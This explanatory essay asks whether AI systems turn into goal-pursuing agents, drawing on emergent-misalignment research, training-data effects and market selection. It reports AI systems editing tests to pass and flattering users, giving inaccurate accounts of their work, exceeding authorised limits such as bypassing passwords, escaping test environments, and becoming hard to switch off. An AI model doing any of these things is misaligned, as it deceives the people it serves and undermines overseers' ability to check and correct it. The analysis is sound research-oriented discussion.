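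Researchers can also look for the character inside the model, as Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) did with persona vectors. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the method, the researcher starts with a plain description of a trait, such as "evil" or a tendency to flatter. Software collects the model's activity on answers that show the trait and on answers that don't, averages each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. Adding a multiple of the resulting vector to the model's activity as it runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Prompts and fine-tuning both move a model along these vectors, which suggests that fine-tuning can act like a permanent prompt.

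In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced such characters to their source. In four open models, they found that misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to the Assistant. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model raised its rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%, and steering a misaligned model brought its rate nearly back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the text behind these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

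Blocking the character during training can also help. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt removed one persona direction throughout a low-rank fine-tune, which trains only a small set of added weights. Broad misalignment was 1.6%, compared with 4.75% when they removed nothing and 4.4% when they removed a random direction, and the model still learned the narrow coding task. But when they steered a full fine-tuning run away from the persona, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%. One plausible reason is that training compensated for the steering, and the compensation remained after the steering stopped.

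The method of fine-tuning also affects whether a model takes on a misaligned character. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5 models, a low-rank fine-tune on insecure code brought out the misaligned character, while full fine-tuning on identical data moved the model away from it. The paper argues that training finds the easiest way to fit the data. Under this explanation, a model with little capacity to change fits the insecure code most easily by shifting to a bad character it can already play, but with more capacity it is easier to learn a separate habit of writing insecure code.

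The change of character is also uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that some questions draw far worse answers than others, and that a model's activity before fine-tuning partly predicts which questions these are. Rao and colleagues varied the order of training and the length of the training texts, and argue that the evidence for emergent misalignment and for ways of repairing it is less robust than earlier papers reported.

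Good characters can generalize in the same way. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples from one ethical system produced a character that applied that system consistently in other situations. This character was more specific than a generic well-behaved assistant.

A character can pass from one model to another through its self-descriptions. In an experiment in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 answer questions about itself, then fine-tuned a clean copy of GPT-4.1 on the answers. The copy behaved in misaligned ways slightly more often than the model that had written the answers, mostly in tasks where it took actions and less in conversation. Fine-tuning on answers from an ordinary GPT-4.1 had no similar effect.

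### Stories about AI in the training text

The Assistant is an AI, and much of what people have written about AI describes machines that turn on them. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text affects behaviour by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data that were nearly identical except for text about AI. One version of the data kept ordinary web text, and another left out most discussion of AI. Two more added invented documents, about 1% of the total, about an AI in a high-stakes situation. The AI chose a harmful action in one version and a good one in the other. The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions, as an AI assistant, in thousands of scenarios. They had written matching documents for only some of these scenarios.

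| Text about AI | Harmful choices, scenarios with matching documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would choose the harmful action half the time, so 45% and 51% may partly reflect models that didn't understand the question well. The fall to 9%, and to 6% on scenarios the documents hadn't covered, is a clearer result. After further training as a chat assistant, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on good stories made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the good stories only in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as adding them throughout.

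After the chat training, the model trained on the harmful stories behaved better than the model trained on ordinary text, perhaps because early examples of bad behaviour made such behaviour easier to train away. Good stories did not protect a model from emergent misalignment later. Tice and colleagues tested only small models, and only with two-choice questions, which may not predict how an agent acts.

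A separate experiment with artificial data, described in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), suggests that harmful text can leave a model more vulnerable to later misalignment. The researchers varied how much misaligned data a model saw in its first phase of training. On the harder of two tasks, more of this data made misalignment from later fine-tuning spread further. The ratio of misalignment in new areas to misalignment in the fine-tuned area rose from about 0.20 to 0.37.

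### When the character gets tools

A model that plays a swindler in a story costs nobody any money. But if software connects the model to an email account, the swindler's letters reach Mrs Hale, and her replies become part of the model's next input. Shanahan and colleagues think the difference between playing at self-interest and really having it then starts to look unimportant. They write that someone who has sent money to a real bank account would take little comfort from knowing that the system was only playing a role. The model itself may still have no goals, but Mrs Hale's loss depends on the whole system, including the email software.

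The claim about the weights is also harder to defend once later training has made the model play one character consistently. A base model can play the swindler or the bookkeeper, depending on the letter, but a finished assistant shows much the same preferences in nearly every conversation, whether or not the prompt mentions them, which comes close to having a disposition. Shanahan and colleagues limited their argument to base models and expected that the line between model and character might blur with further training.

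Marks and colleagues describe several views of where a language model's agency might lie. In one, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own, so understanding the character is enough to predict the system. In the opposite view, the model is an alien agent that only plays the Assistant and could stop. A middle view is that training may teach a model to choose among characters. Suppose one character knows about events up to 2025 and another only up to 2020, and developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to switch to the second character whenever the subject comes up. The system would then be hiding what it knows, even though neither character would be lying.

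None of these views has decisive evidence. Marks and colleagues point out that finished models, given text outside a chat, mostly continue it as a base model would, and they count this against the mask view. They are uncertain whether the character will explain less of a model's behaviour as post-training grows, since more post-training gives a model more opportunity to learn to pursue goals in some way other than playing a character. But their impression is that the character remained as good a guide to behaviour through 2025, when post-training expanded substantially.

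Yoshua Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) links imitation to incidents one summer in which AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems. He notes that people pursuing goals wrote the training text, so the patterns a model reproduces carry those unstated goals. He uses words like "seek" as shorthand for a mechanism, as people do when they say a plant seeks sunlight.

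Bengio suggests that AI systems may acquire a goal of self-preservation because reinforcement learning favours it as an instrumental goal, or because it is a constant theme in the human writing they imitate. Since either could explain it, an arbitrary goal is a better test of whether a goal came from imitation. Marks and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4 with the beginning of a private thought about hiding its "secret goal", and the model completed it with making paperclips, the stock example in stories of AI disaster. Its training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, which suggests that the model took the goal from those stories. The prompt asked for a secret goal, though, so the result doesn't show that the model acts on one. Bengio presents his explanations as hypotheses. One of his proposals is to recast training texts as claims that somebody made, so that a model doesn't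 learn to continue them in the writer's voice.

### How stable is a character?

The main argument against worrying about characters is that they are shallow. A goal that exists only while a conversation supports it can't drive a plan that lasts for months, and another sentence can replace it. In an extreme case, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned into a Hitler persona in an earlier experiment identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time with no instructions, 69% of the time when told to be funny when role-playing, and never when told to adopt an unexpected character. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that Marks and colleagues' account doesn't settle how coherent a character will be.

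An unstable character is poorly suited to long-term scheming, but it can be absent during a safety test and appear afterwards. Some models in *Conditional misalignment* gave misaligned answers at a significant rate when the context resembled their training data. Similarly, after standard training, the misaligned model behaved well in chat but not in agentic tasks. A scaffold can make a character more stable by putting the same instructions and the record of past actions into every call, much as a hidden note would fix the object in the guessing game.

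Giving a character tools at least makes its goals easier to study. In conversation, a model's only actions are its words, so it has little chance to say one thing and do another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a coding agent has more opportunities to be caught doing this. The paper also treats it as an open question which drives, if any, language models have.

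In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even advanced systems trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. They answer six arguments to the contrary, most of which concern a subroutine inside the imitator, such as a learned optimiser. Their conclusion does not rule out fraud, which a system could commit while imitating people faithfully. It also covers only imitation, whereas the assistants that companies sell have also been trained with reinforcement learning.

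## Do developers, users and markets select for goal pursuit?

Companies train many versions of an assistant and sell only a few, so the assistants people use have already been chosen over others several times. Selection pressure is any process that keeps or spreads some systems over others because of how they behave. It can produce goal pursuit that nobody designed if systems vary, if people keep, copy or fund the ones that achieve more, and if the next systems start from those.

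Suppose a developer is building an assistant for office work. Half of its tasks contain an obstacle, such as a crashed program or a supplier who refuses, and it completes all the others. When it meets an obstacle, the assistant either stops and reports it or tries to get round it, and four in five of these attempts succeed. A version that tries to get round 30% of obstacles completes 62% of its tasks. The developer trains one variant that tries 20% of the time and another that tries 40%. The first completes 58% of its tasks and the second 66%, so she keeps the second and trains variants of that. After seven rounds the assistant tries to get round every obstacle and completes 90% of its tasks. Because she has looked only at completion rates, she may not know that she has been selecting for persistence.

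Now suppose that one obstacle in ten is a deliberate limit, such as a password the assistant wasn't given, and that getting round it still counts as completing the task. Over the same seven rounds, the share of tasks in which the assistant tries to cross such a limit rises from 1.5% to 5%. The developer could subtract points for each attempt, but the penalty would have to be worth more than eight completed tasks before less persistent variants won. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) finds a similar weakness in agents that give fixed weights to a task and a rule of conduct: if the task is valuable enough, the agent almost always breaks the rule. It would be better to train the assistant to recognise limits, so that it stopped at the password but still found a way round the crashed program.

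### Passing tests

Developers usually compare versions of a model by how many tasks each one completes. For programming, that often means how many tests its code passes, even though developers want programs that work. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025. The model sometimes returned the values that a test expected, or changed the test, instead of writing a general solution. Neither Anthropic nor its customers had asked for this. Yudkowsky and Soares think it happened because training rewards any cheating it fails to detect.

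They also say that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. The cheating is weak evidence for that, because a model that types in the expected answer has stopped trying to solve the problem. But the cheating does show that selection favours whatever raises the measured score, and persistence will often raise it.

### Winning approval

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

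The update combined several changes that had looked good separately. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI then let a small number of users try the new version, and they seemed to like it. The standard evaluations also looked good, but none of the checks before launch measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users liked it, and later called that the wrong decision. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the flattery because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause it.

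OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to give answers that would serve people well over time, but it selected for answers that people liked when they read them. In its first statement, which a forum user copied into *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A habit of agreeing was enough to win approval, so the model didn't need approval as a goal. But the process that produced the model did steer toward approval, and would have produced a blunter one if users had marked flattery down.

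### Holding attention

YouTube's recommender shows how selection can change the kind of system a company builds. In 2016 Paul Covington and two colleagues at Google described a version that was mostly a predictor. One neural network learned from past viewing to predict which video a user would watch next, and its predictions narrowed millions of videos to a few hundred. A second network ranked those by how long the user would probably watch. But the engineers used live A/B tests to make the final choice between versions, so they could keep a version for its effect on viewers as well as its accuracy.

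In 2019 Minmin Chen and colleagues, also at Google, described a YouTube recommender that used reinforcement learning. It treated each recommendation as an action and received a reward based on what the user did over the following hours. The *New York Times* reported that year that Chen had called it YouTube's most successful launch in two years, with views across the site up by nearly 1%. She also said that it could lead users toward a different state, rather than recommend what was already familiar as older systems did.

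A recommender rewarded over several hours has the same incentive that made the petrol forecast less accurate, because a video that opens up a new interest can lead to many more views. The 1% gain doesn't show how much came from changing viewers and how much from matching them better. Either way, viewing time is a poor measure of whether people are glad they watched, and YouTube has also used surveys to find this out.

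### Taking over work

ChatGPT could only converse when OpenAI released it in November 2022. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins that let it browse the web and run code. In October 2024 Anthropic released a trial version of Claude that could operate a computer's mouse and keyboard. Four agent products followed in the first seven months of 2025: OpenAI's Operator, which used a web browser, then Claude Code, Codex and ChatGPT agent. By 2026 OpenAI was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra, built to do difficult work from start to finish with little human involvement, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

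*If Anyone Builds It* says that the companies took this direction because users wanted it and investors were excited about it. It cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year, and similar announcements by Microsoft, Google and xAI. These statements are good evidence of what the companies had decided to build, but weaker evidence of demand, because the companies sell the products.

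*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence of what firms are adopting. It reports a survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June for the consultancy McKinsey. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. For smaller organisations the figure stayed at about 22%. Plain chatbots were still the most widespread product, and 47% of all respondents reported scaling them across the organisation, compared with about 20% for agents.

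A visible rise in profits was not the reason large firms adopted agents. The share of respondents who credited AI with any effect on operating profit was 37%, about the same as a year earlier, but 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. A firm that chooses suppliers based on staff reports is selecting for products that make work feel faster, and these may not be the products that increase profits.

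About 6% of respondents attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its value significant. In most business functions, their organisations were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents. If competitors copy these firms, agents will spread further. However, the group has only 92 respondents. Their firms also spend more on AI and redesign more of their work around it, so the agents may not explain the profits.

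Coding agents also compete with ordinary software. Almost a third of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one product or feature because it could build its own with a coding agent. The software the agent writes may still be a plain tool, such as a program for tracking stock.

### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, argues that competition will probably make the most influential AI agents selfish. By "selfish" he means that they behave in ways that spread their own designs at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

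He borrows three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. The members of a population must differ, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. None of this requires genes, and web browsers meet all three conditions. Users left Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Microsoft later built its own browser on the technology behind Chrome.

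To argue that these conditions lead to selfishness, Hendrycks imagines one company whose agent must never break the law and another whose agent must only avoid getting caught. The second agent has all the first one's options and more, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. He expects competition to remove human checks too, because a firm that hasn't needed to correct its system for months will stop paying people to monitor it.

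He also thinks that selection will favour systems that seem useful, gain influence or are hard to switch off. A system that a firm relies on for its daily operations is more likely to survive than one that is easy to remove. Something like this happened to GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it to paying customers within days, and it stayed in ChatGPT until early 2026. Users' attachment to the model kept it running, without any need for the model to plan this.

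### Does AI development meet the conditions?

AI development loosely meets all three conditions. Models and products vary, although many products run on the same few models. Later systems resemble earlier ones, even when trained from scratch, because developers reuse designs, data and training tasks. Some systems also spread faster than others.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept this but dispute what follows from it. They point out that selection among AI systems is unlike selection in the wild. Developers redesign systems in large jumps and copy ideas from rivals, so there are no clear family lines. Above all, people decide which systems survive. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, and many breeders have produced meek, obedient animals. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". They say his conditions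 cover any selection, but his prediction of selfishness fits only blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites in support of his three conditions, has room for both sides. It gives the change in the average value of a trait, z, from one generation to the next:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here w is the number of successors a system has, which could mean copies or customers, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is how much successors differ from the system they replace. The first term measures selection, and the second measures change between a system and its successors, including deliberate redesign.

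Suppose three companies sell the office assistants that try to get round 20%, 30% and 40% of obstacles, and each wins customers in proportion to its completion rate. The first term is then 0.0043, so average persistence rises from 30% to 30.4%. If every company also trains its next version to be one percentage point less persistent, the average falls to 29.4%, because the small design change outweighs the mild market preference. The developer who kept only the best of three variants moved persistence by ten points in a single round, far more than these customers did.

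The equation therefore supports Boudry and Friederich's view of who has the most control today, but developers can only redesign what they notice. The developer in the example never looked at persistence, and OpenAI had no test for flattery.

Boudry and Friederich's comparison with breeding also doesn't undermine the case for goal pursuit. A good sheepdog persistently pursues a goal and stops when the shepherd whistles, and breeders selected for both traits. Obedience makes a dog less dangerous to its owner without making it less of an agent. Boudry and Friederich also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", since people have bred dogs to fight and may build AI systems to kill.

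*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that selection for usefulness makes AI systems submissive, and that the danger is therefore flattery that confirms people's unhealthy beliefs. GPT-4o fits that description. But a coding agent that finishes its owner's job is also useful, and it may have to overcome many obstacles to do so.

### If people stop choosing

Hendrycks's stronger conclusion becomes more plausible if AI systems start to copy themselves without human permission. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and agree that it would be very dangerous. Boudry repeats the warning in the 2026 Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, where he calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in software as well as in biology.

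For now, people decide which systems get computing power, as *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out, but how long that will last is in dispute. Boudry charged Müller, Steels and Szathmáry with overstating how close the danger is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, support the distinction Müller and colleagues draw between "breeder" settings, which people control, and open "ecosystems", but say that regulators need a measurable line between them. To be feral, a system would have to not just break out of a test but also make copies that kept running, differed from one another and spread at different rates.

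Selfish systems might also pretend to be obedient so that people keep choosing them. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. For selection to gradually produce such deception, each generation would have to be slightly more deceptive than the last without developers noticing and responding.

### The launch that OpenAI called off

Developers did notice something of this kind in September 2026, when OpenAI called off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them.

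Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between pushing through obstacles and staying within permitted limits. The office example suggests that this trade-off would arise if a model can't reliably tell a limit from any other obstacle. However, the reports don't establish that selection for persistence caused the problem, and OpenAI is still investigating.

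Calling off a launch is strong pressure in the other direction, since it removes a version from the market. But this pressure came late. Mint notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had found the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, more likely than two earlier ones to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, and OpenAI released that model. The company also plans to keep refining GPT-6.1 Astra, so the design may well have successors.

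A company that holds back a persistent model also bears most of the loss, while everybody shares the benefit. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes the general problem. People can keep AI systems well behaved by supporting the ones that behave well, but if everyone shares the benefits equally, those who skip the effort do better, and the practice may die out.

### Liability, refusal and cost

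Courts can make companies pay for what their systems do. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds on bereavement fares. That chatbot only displayed text, so this kind of liability doesn't in itself favour tools over agents. It favours systems whose mistakes don't cause provable losses, and an owner pays nothing when an agent crosses a limit without doing visible harm.

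Users can refuse too, and Claude Code's users reject many of the plans it presents, but most have switched off some of its requests for approval. Firms seem more hesitant about cost. One respondent in five in the McKinsey survey said that operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI. Firms with the largest gains were about three times as likely as others to report that costs had constrained their use of coding agents. Agents make many more calls to a model than chatbots do, so high prices slow their spread. Even so, 60% of respondents expected their organisation to invest more in AI over the next year.

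The pressure toward goal pursuit is stronger in software development, especially at large firms. Tests show within minutes whether an agent succeeded, but if it oversteps a limit, the harm may appear months later or not at all. The pressure is also strong inside AI companies, where developers can quickly compare many versions and keep only the best.

Restraint has the advantage where a failure is easy to see and to trace to one product. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days because everyone could read its answers. In *Alignment by Socialization*, an agent that always puts its task first does well while only tasks earn rewards, but is eliminated the first time its conduct counts. In most office work, neither the pressure for goal pursuit nor the pressure for restraint seems to dominate yet. Results are harder to check there than in programming, and smaller firms have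 barely increased their use of agents in a year.

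## Have companies, markets and evolution made agents out of parts that were not?

People who expect agency to emerge from AI tools often cite evolution, markets and companies as precedents. Natural selection produced animals that pursue goals without anyone choosing among the variants, whereas people compare versions of AI products and keep some of them. Whether a precedent supports the expectation depends on what its parts were, what joined them, and whether the whole passes the adaptation test.

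### Goals without foresight

Some bacteria find oxygen by swimming straight for a while, tumbling, and setting off again in a random direction. If every run lasts one second, a bacterium makes no progress on average. Suppose a mutation makes a run last two seconds whenever the oxygen level is rising. If the bacterium moves along a line, half its runs go toward the oxygen and half go away, so on average two runs take three seconds and carry it one second's swim closer. It now drifts toward the oxygen at a third of its full speed, and its descendants outgrow the others, though nothing had to foresee where the oxygen was.

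The bacterium passes the adaptation test within a narrow range. The length of each run depends on how swimming has just changed the oxygen level around it, so if swimming had a different effect, the bacterium would behave differently. But if the oxygen-rich water also contained a poison that the bacterium couldn't detect, it would still swim there, and only later generations might avoid it.

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a stricter test for animals. To pass, an animal must learn to switch actions when food that used to follow one action starts to follow another, which rats can do. The philosopher Samir Okasha describes this test in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) and thinks it is too strict, because an animal might act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn new links between cause and effect.

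Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) sets out when biologists are right to speak of goals. As Robert A. Wilson's review explains, Okasha distinguishes the organisms that selection produces, which biologists can often usefully treat as agents, from the process of selection, which they usually can't. Okasha also finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that natural selection maximises fitness.

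One of Okasha's examples shows why natural selection doesn't steer toward what is good for a species. Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry an X chromosome with genes that disrupt sperm production, so none of their sperm carry a Y. These males produce far fewer sperm, and all their offspring are daughters. The trait evolved because it puts more copies of that X into the next generation. If every male carried it, the next generation would have no males and the species would die out. Selection can still favor the trait because it depends only on which chromosomes are leaving more copies now.

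Okasha's condition for an organism is "unity of purpose", which means that its traits must have evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its own survival and reproduction. An ant infected with a liver fluke only partly meets this condition. It forages like any other ant, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it and pick up the parasite. A biologist who assumed that all of the ant's behavior served the ant would misunderstand it. Wilson objects that the condition, read strictly, would exclude nearly every organism, since few are free of internal conflict. He suggests treating unity as a matter of degree, which seems right, because people also have goals that clash.

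### From cells to bodies

An animal's body is the clearest case of many parts becoming one agent. The ancestors of its cells lived alone, but the cells are now joined mostly by a common fate. They descend from one fertilised egg and carry nearly the same genes, and the genes in a skin cell reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm.

A mutant cell can still gain for a while by multiplying at the others' expense, as in cancer. Okasha lists three mechanisms that evolved to suppress such conflicts. Fair meiosis gives both copies of a gene an even chance of entering an egg or sperm, though the fruit fly's X chromosome breaks this rule. Animals usually inherit mitochondria, small structures with their own genes, from only one parent, so two rival lines don't compete inside one cell. In programmed cell death, some cells destroy themselves for the good of the body. These mechanisms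 evolved without any agreement among the cells, because bodies with less internal conflict left more descendants.

### How a swarm chooses a home

Insect colonies are partway between a body and a crowd, because their members can move separately but mostly reproduce through a queen. When a honeybee colony divides, thousands of bees cluster on a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a hollow to live in. A scout that finds one returns and does a waggle dance that shows its direction and distance. Scouts dance longer and with more energy for better sites.

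In 2001 the biologists Thomas Seeley and Susannah Buhrman gave honeybee swarms a choice of five nest boxes, one excellent and four acceptable. The swarms chose the excellent box in four trials out of five. Swarms choosing at random would do this well less than 1% of the time.

No bee has to compare the five boxes. Each scout dances less every time she returns, and scouts from poorer sites start with shorter dances, so support for those sites dies out sooner. If a scout from the excellent box makes 90 circuits on her first return and 15 fewer on each later one, she makes 315 before she stops. A scout who starts at 30 for a poorer box makes 45 in all. A threefold difference in the first dance becomes a sevenfold difference in total dancing, which sends more new scouts to the better box, and they dance for it in turn. When enough scouts are at one site together, they return and set the swarm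 flying.

If the researchers had made the excellent box cramped, its scouts would have danced less and the swarm would probably have chosen another box. The swarm therefore passes the adaptation test for choosing a home, although the comparison happens across the cluster rather than within any single bee.

Okasha concedes that a group is an agent only when it resembles a single organism in this way, because its members' selfish interests can undermine its unity of purpose. Honeybee workers keep such interests in check by eating eggs that other workers lay, which leaves the queen's eggs to hatch. Not all social insects have such a check. Wilson describes fire ants whose workers, if they carry one version of a gene, behead queens that lack it.

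### Traders who bid at random

Markets join parts with conflicting interests, since buyers want low prices and sellers want high ones. After the 1987 stock market crash, which many people blamed on computerised trading, the economist Shyam Sunder designed a course on trading programs. His students wrote strategies for a simulated auction and asked him to compete. He recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* (2023) that he and his colleague Dhananjay Gode responded with a single line of code.

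Their market had six buyers and six sellers. Each buyer had a private value for every unit it could buy, and each seller had a private cost for every unit it could sell. Sellers asked for a random price between their cost and $200, buyers bid a random price between zero and their value, and a trade took place when a bid met an ask. The traders were programs that had no memory, did not learn, and did not look for the best price.

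Economists measure the result by allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that traders realise. Suppose two buyers value a good at $100 and $60, and two sellers have costs of $30 and $70. The most they can gain is $70, when the $100 buyer trades with the $30 seller and the other two stay out. If the $60 buyer instead trades with the $30 seller, and the $100 buyer with the $70 seller, each trade gains $30 and efficiency is 60/70, or 86%. Efficiency in this example can't fall below that as long as nobody trades at a loss and trading continues until no profitable deal remains. Random bidding also favours the better match, because buyers with high values tend to bid more and sellers with low costs tend to ask less.

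Gode and Sunder (1993) reported the results in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*. According to the survey *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012), business students trading by hand and the random programs both reached efficiencies close to 99%. Programs that could also trade at a loss reached about 90% or less. Surprised, Gode and Sunder spent months looking for errors in their software, but none of the bugs they found changed the results. They concluded that the efficiency came largely from the structure of the auction, regardless of the traders' motives or intelligence.

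Later work has weakened that conclusion. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, show that the random traders' prices didn't settle down the way human traders' prices did. The median standard deviation of prices was 8.53 in the simulations and 1.70 with human traders. They also dispute that the no-loss rule is part of the market, since an auctioneer could enforce it only by knowing what the goods were worth to each buyer. A buyer who never pays more than her own value is using a little judgment, so the traders' own behavior produced part of the result. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, found that average prices could miss the theoretical level when supply and demand were asymmetric, and that traders with very simple learning came much closer to human results.

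The auction's rules matter too. Gode and Sunder's auction cancelled all outstanding offers after every trade, so the traders had to bid afresh. Gode and Sunder had treated this rule as a simplification. In *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011) ran a similar market 500 times with 200 random traders. Mean efficiency was 91% with the rule and 50% when old offers stayed in place.

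Even an efficiency of 99% would not make the auction an agent. An economist calculates the figure afterwards from the values and costs, and nothing in the auction depends on it. When LiCalzi and colleagues changed the rule and efficiency fell by nearly half, no trader did anything to restore it. If every sale in the small example began to cause $80 of smoke damage to the neighbours, even the best trade would do more harm than good. A system that steered toward the greatest total gain would stop trading, but the random traders would carry on, because the damage doesn't affect anyone's bid.

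The auction is more like a marble in a bowl, an example Okasha takes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. The marble comes to rest at the bottom from many starting points, but Nagel didn't count it as pursuing a goal. Real markets contain people who do pursue goals. If a government taxes the smoke, it is the government that has noticed the damage and acted on it, and the market passes the tax along in its prices.

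### Three judges

Companies and courts are made of people, so they can't show how agents arise from parts that aren't agents. They can show how a group comes to hold a position that most of its members reject. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages for breaking a contract. By law, he owes them if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did he break it? | Does he owe damages? |
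| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but two judges out of three accept each premise and two out of three reject the conclusion that follows. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) call this the doctrinal paradox and point out that the outcome depends on how the court chooses to vote. The defendant wins if the judges vote on the case as a whole, but loses if they vote on each issue and apply the law to the results.

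The paradox can also occur in reverse. The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* discusses a case in which either inadmissible evidence or a forced confession would justify a retrial. One judge finds only that evidence was inadmissible, another finds only that the confession was forced, and the third finds neither. A majority rejects each ground, yet two of the three judges favour a retrial.

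Changing the voting method doesn't remove the difficulty in general. List and Pettit, in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no method can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it accepts every consistent combination of individual views, counts members equally, and treats all the questions alike. To be consistent, a group has to give up one of these conditions. It might settle some questions by vote and derive the rest, but then it may adopt a course that "a majority individually reject", as Pettit puts it in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016).

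*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* explains that this dilemma is central to List and Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011), which argues that groups have a degree of autonomy from their members. Suppose the court votes on the premises and orders the defendant to pay, although only Judge A thinks he should. A month later another customer sues over the same contract and the same conduct. If the court follows its earlier findings, it has to rule for her too, even if Judge A has retired and none of the remaining judges agrees with the result. Anyone who polled the judges on who should win would predict the wrong ruling. The court has views of its own in the sense that predicting its ruling correctly requires its record and its rule for using that record.

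The autonomy is modest, since the first ruling still followed from the judges' votes on the premises. A court can also hold consistent views without pursuing any goal. A company usually has a goal, such as profit, along with accounts that show whether it is meeting that goal and managers who can change course. That is enough to pass the adaptation test, and the company can keep passing it after its founders leave.

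On Pettit's account, people become a group agent by undertaking to reason together. In *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Townsend raises the puzzle that this looks like something a group could do only if it were already an agent. People have a plausible way out, because one judge can notice that the court's judgments clash and the others can each agree to a rule for avoiding it. Cells can't do this, and their rules came from selection among bodies. A collection of tools would need either selection or a person to supply its rules.

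### Networks of AI systems

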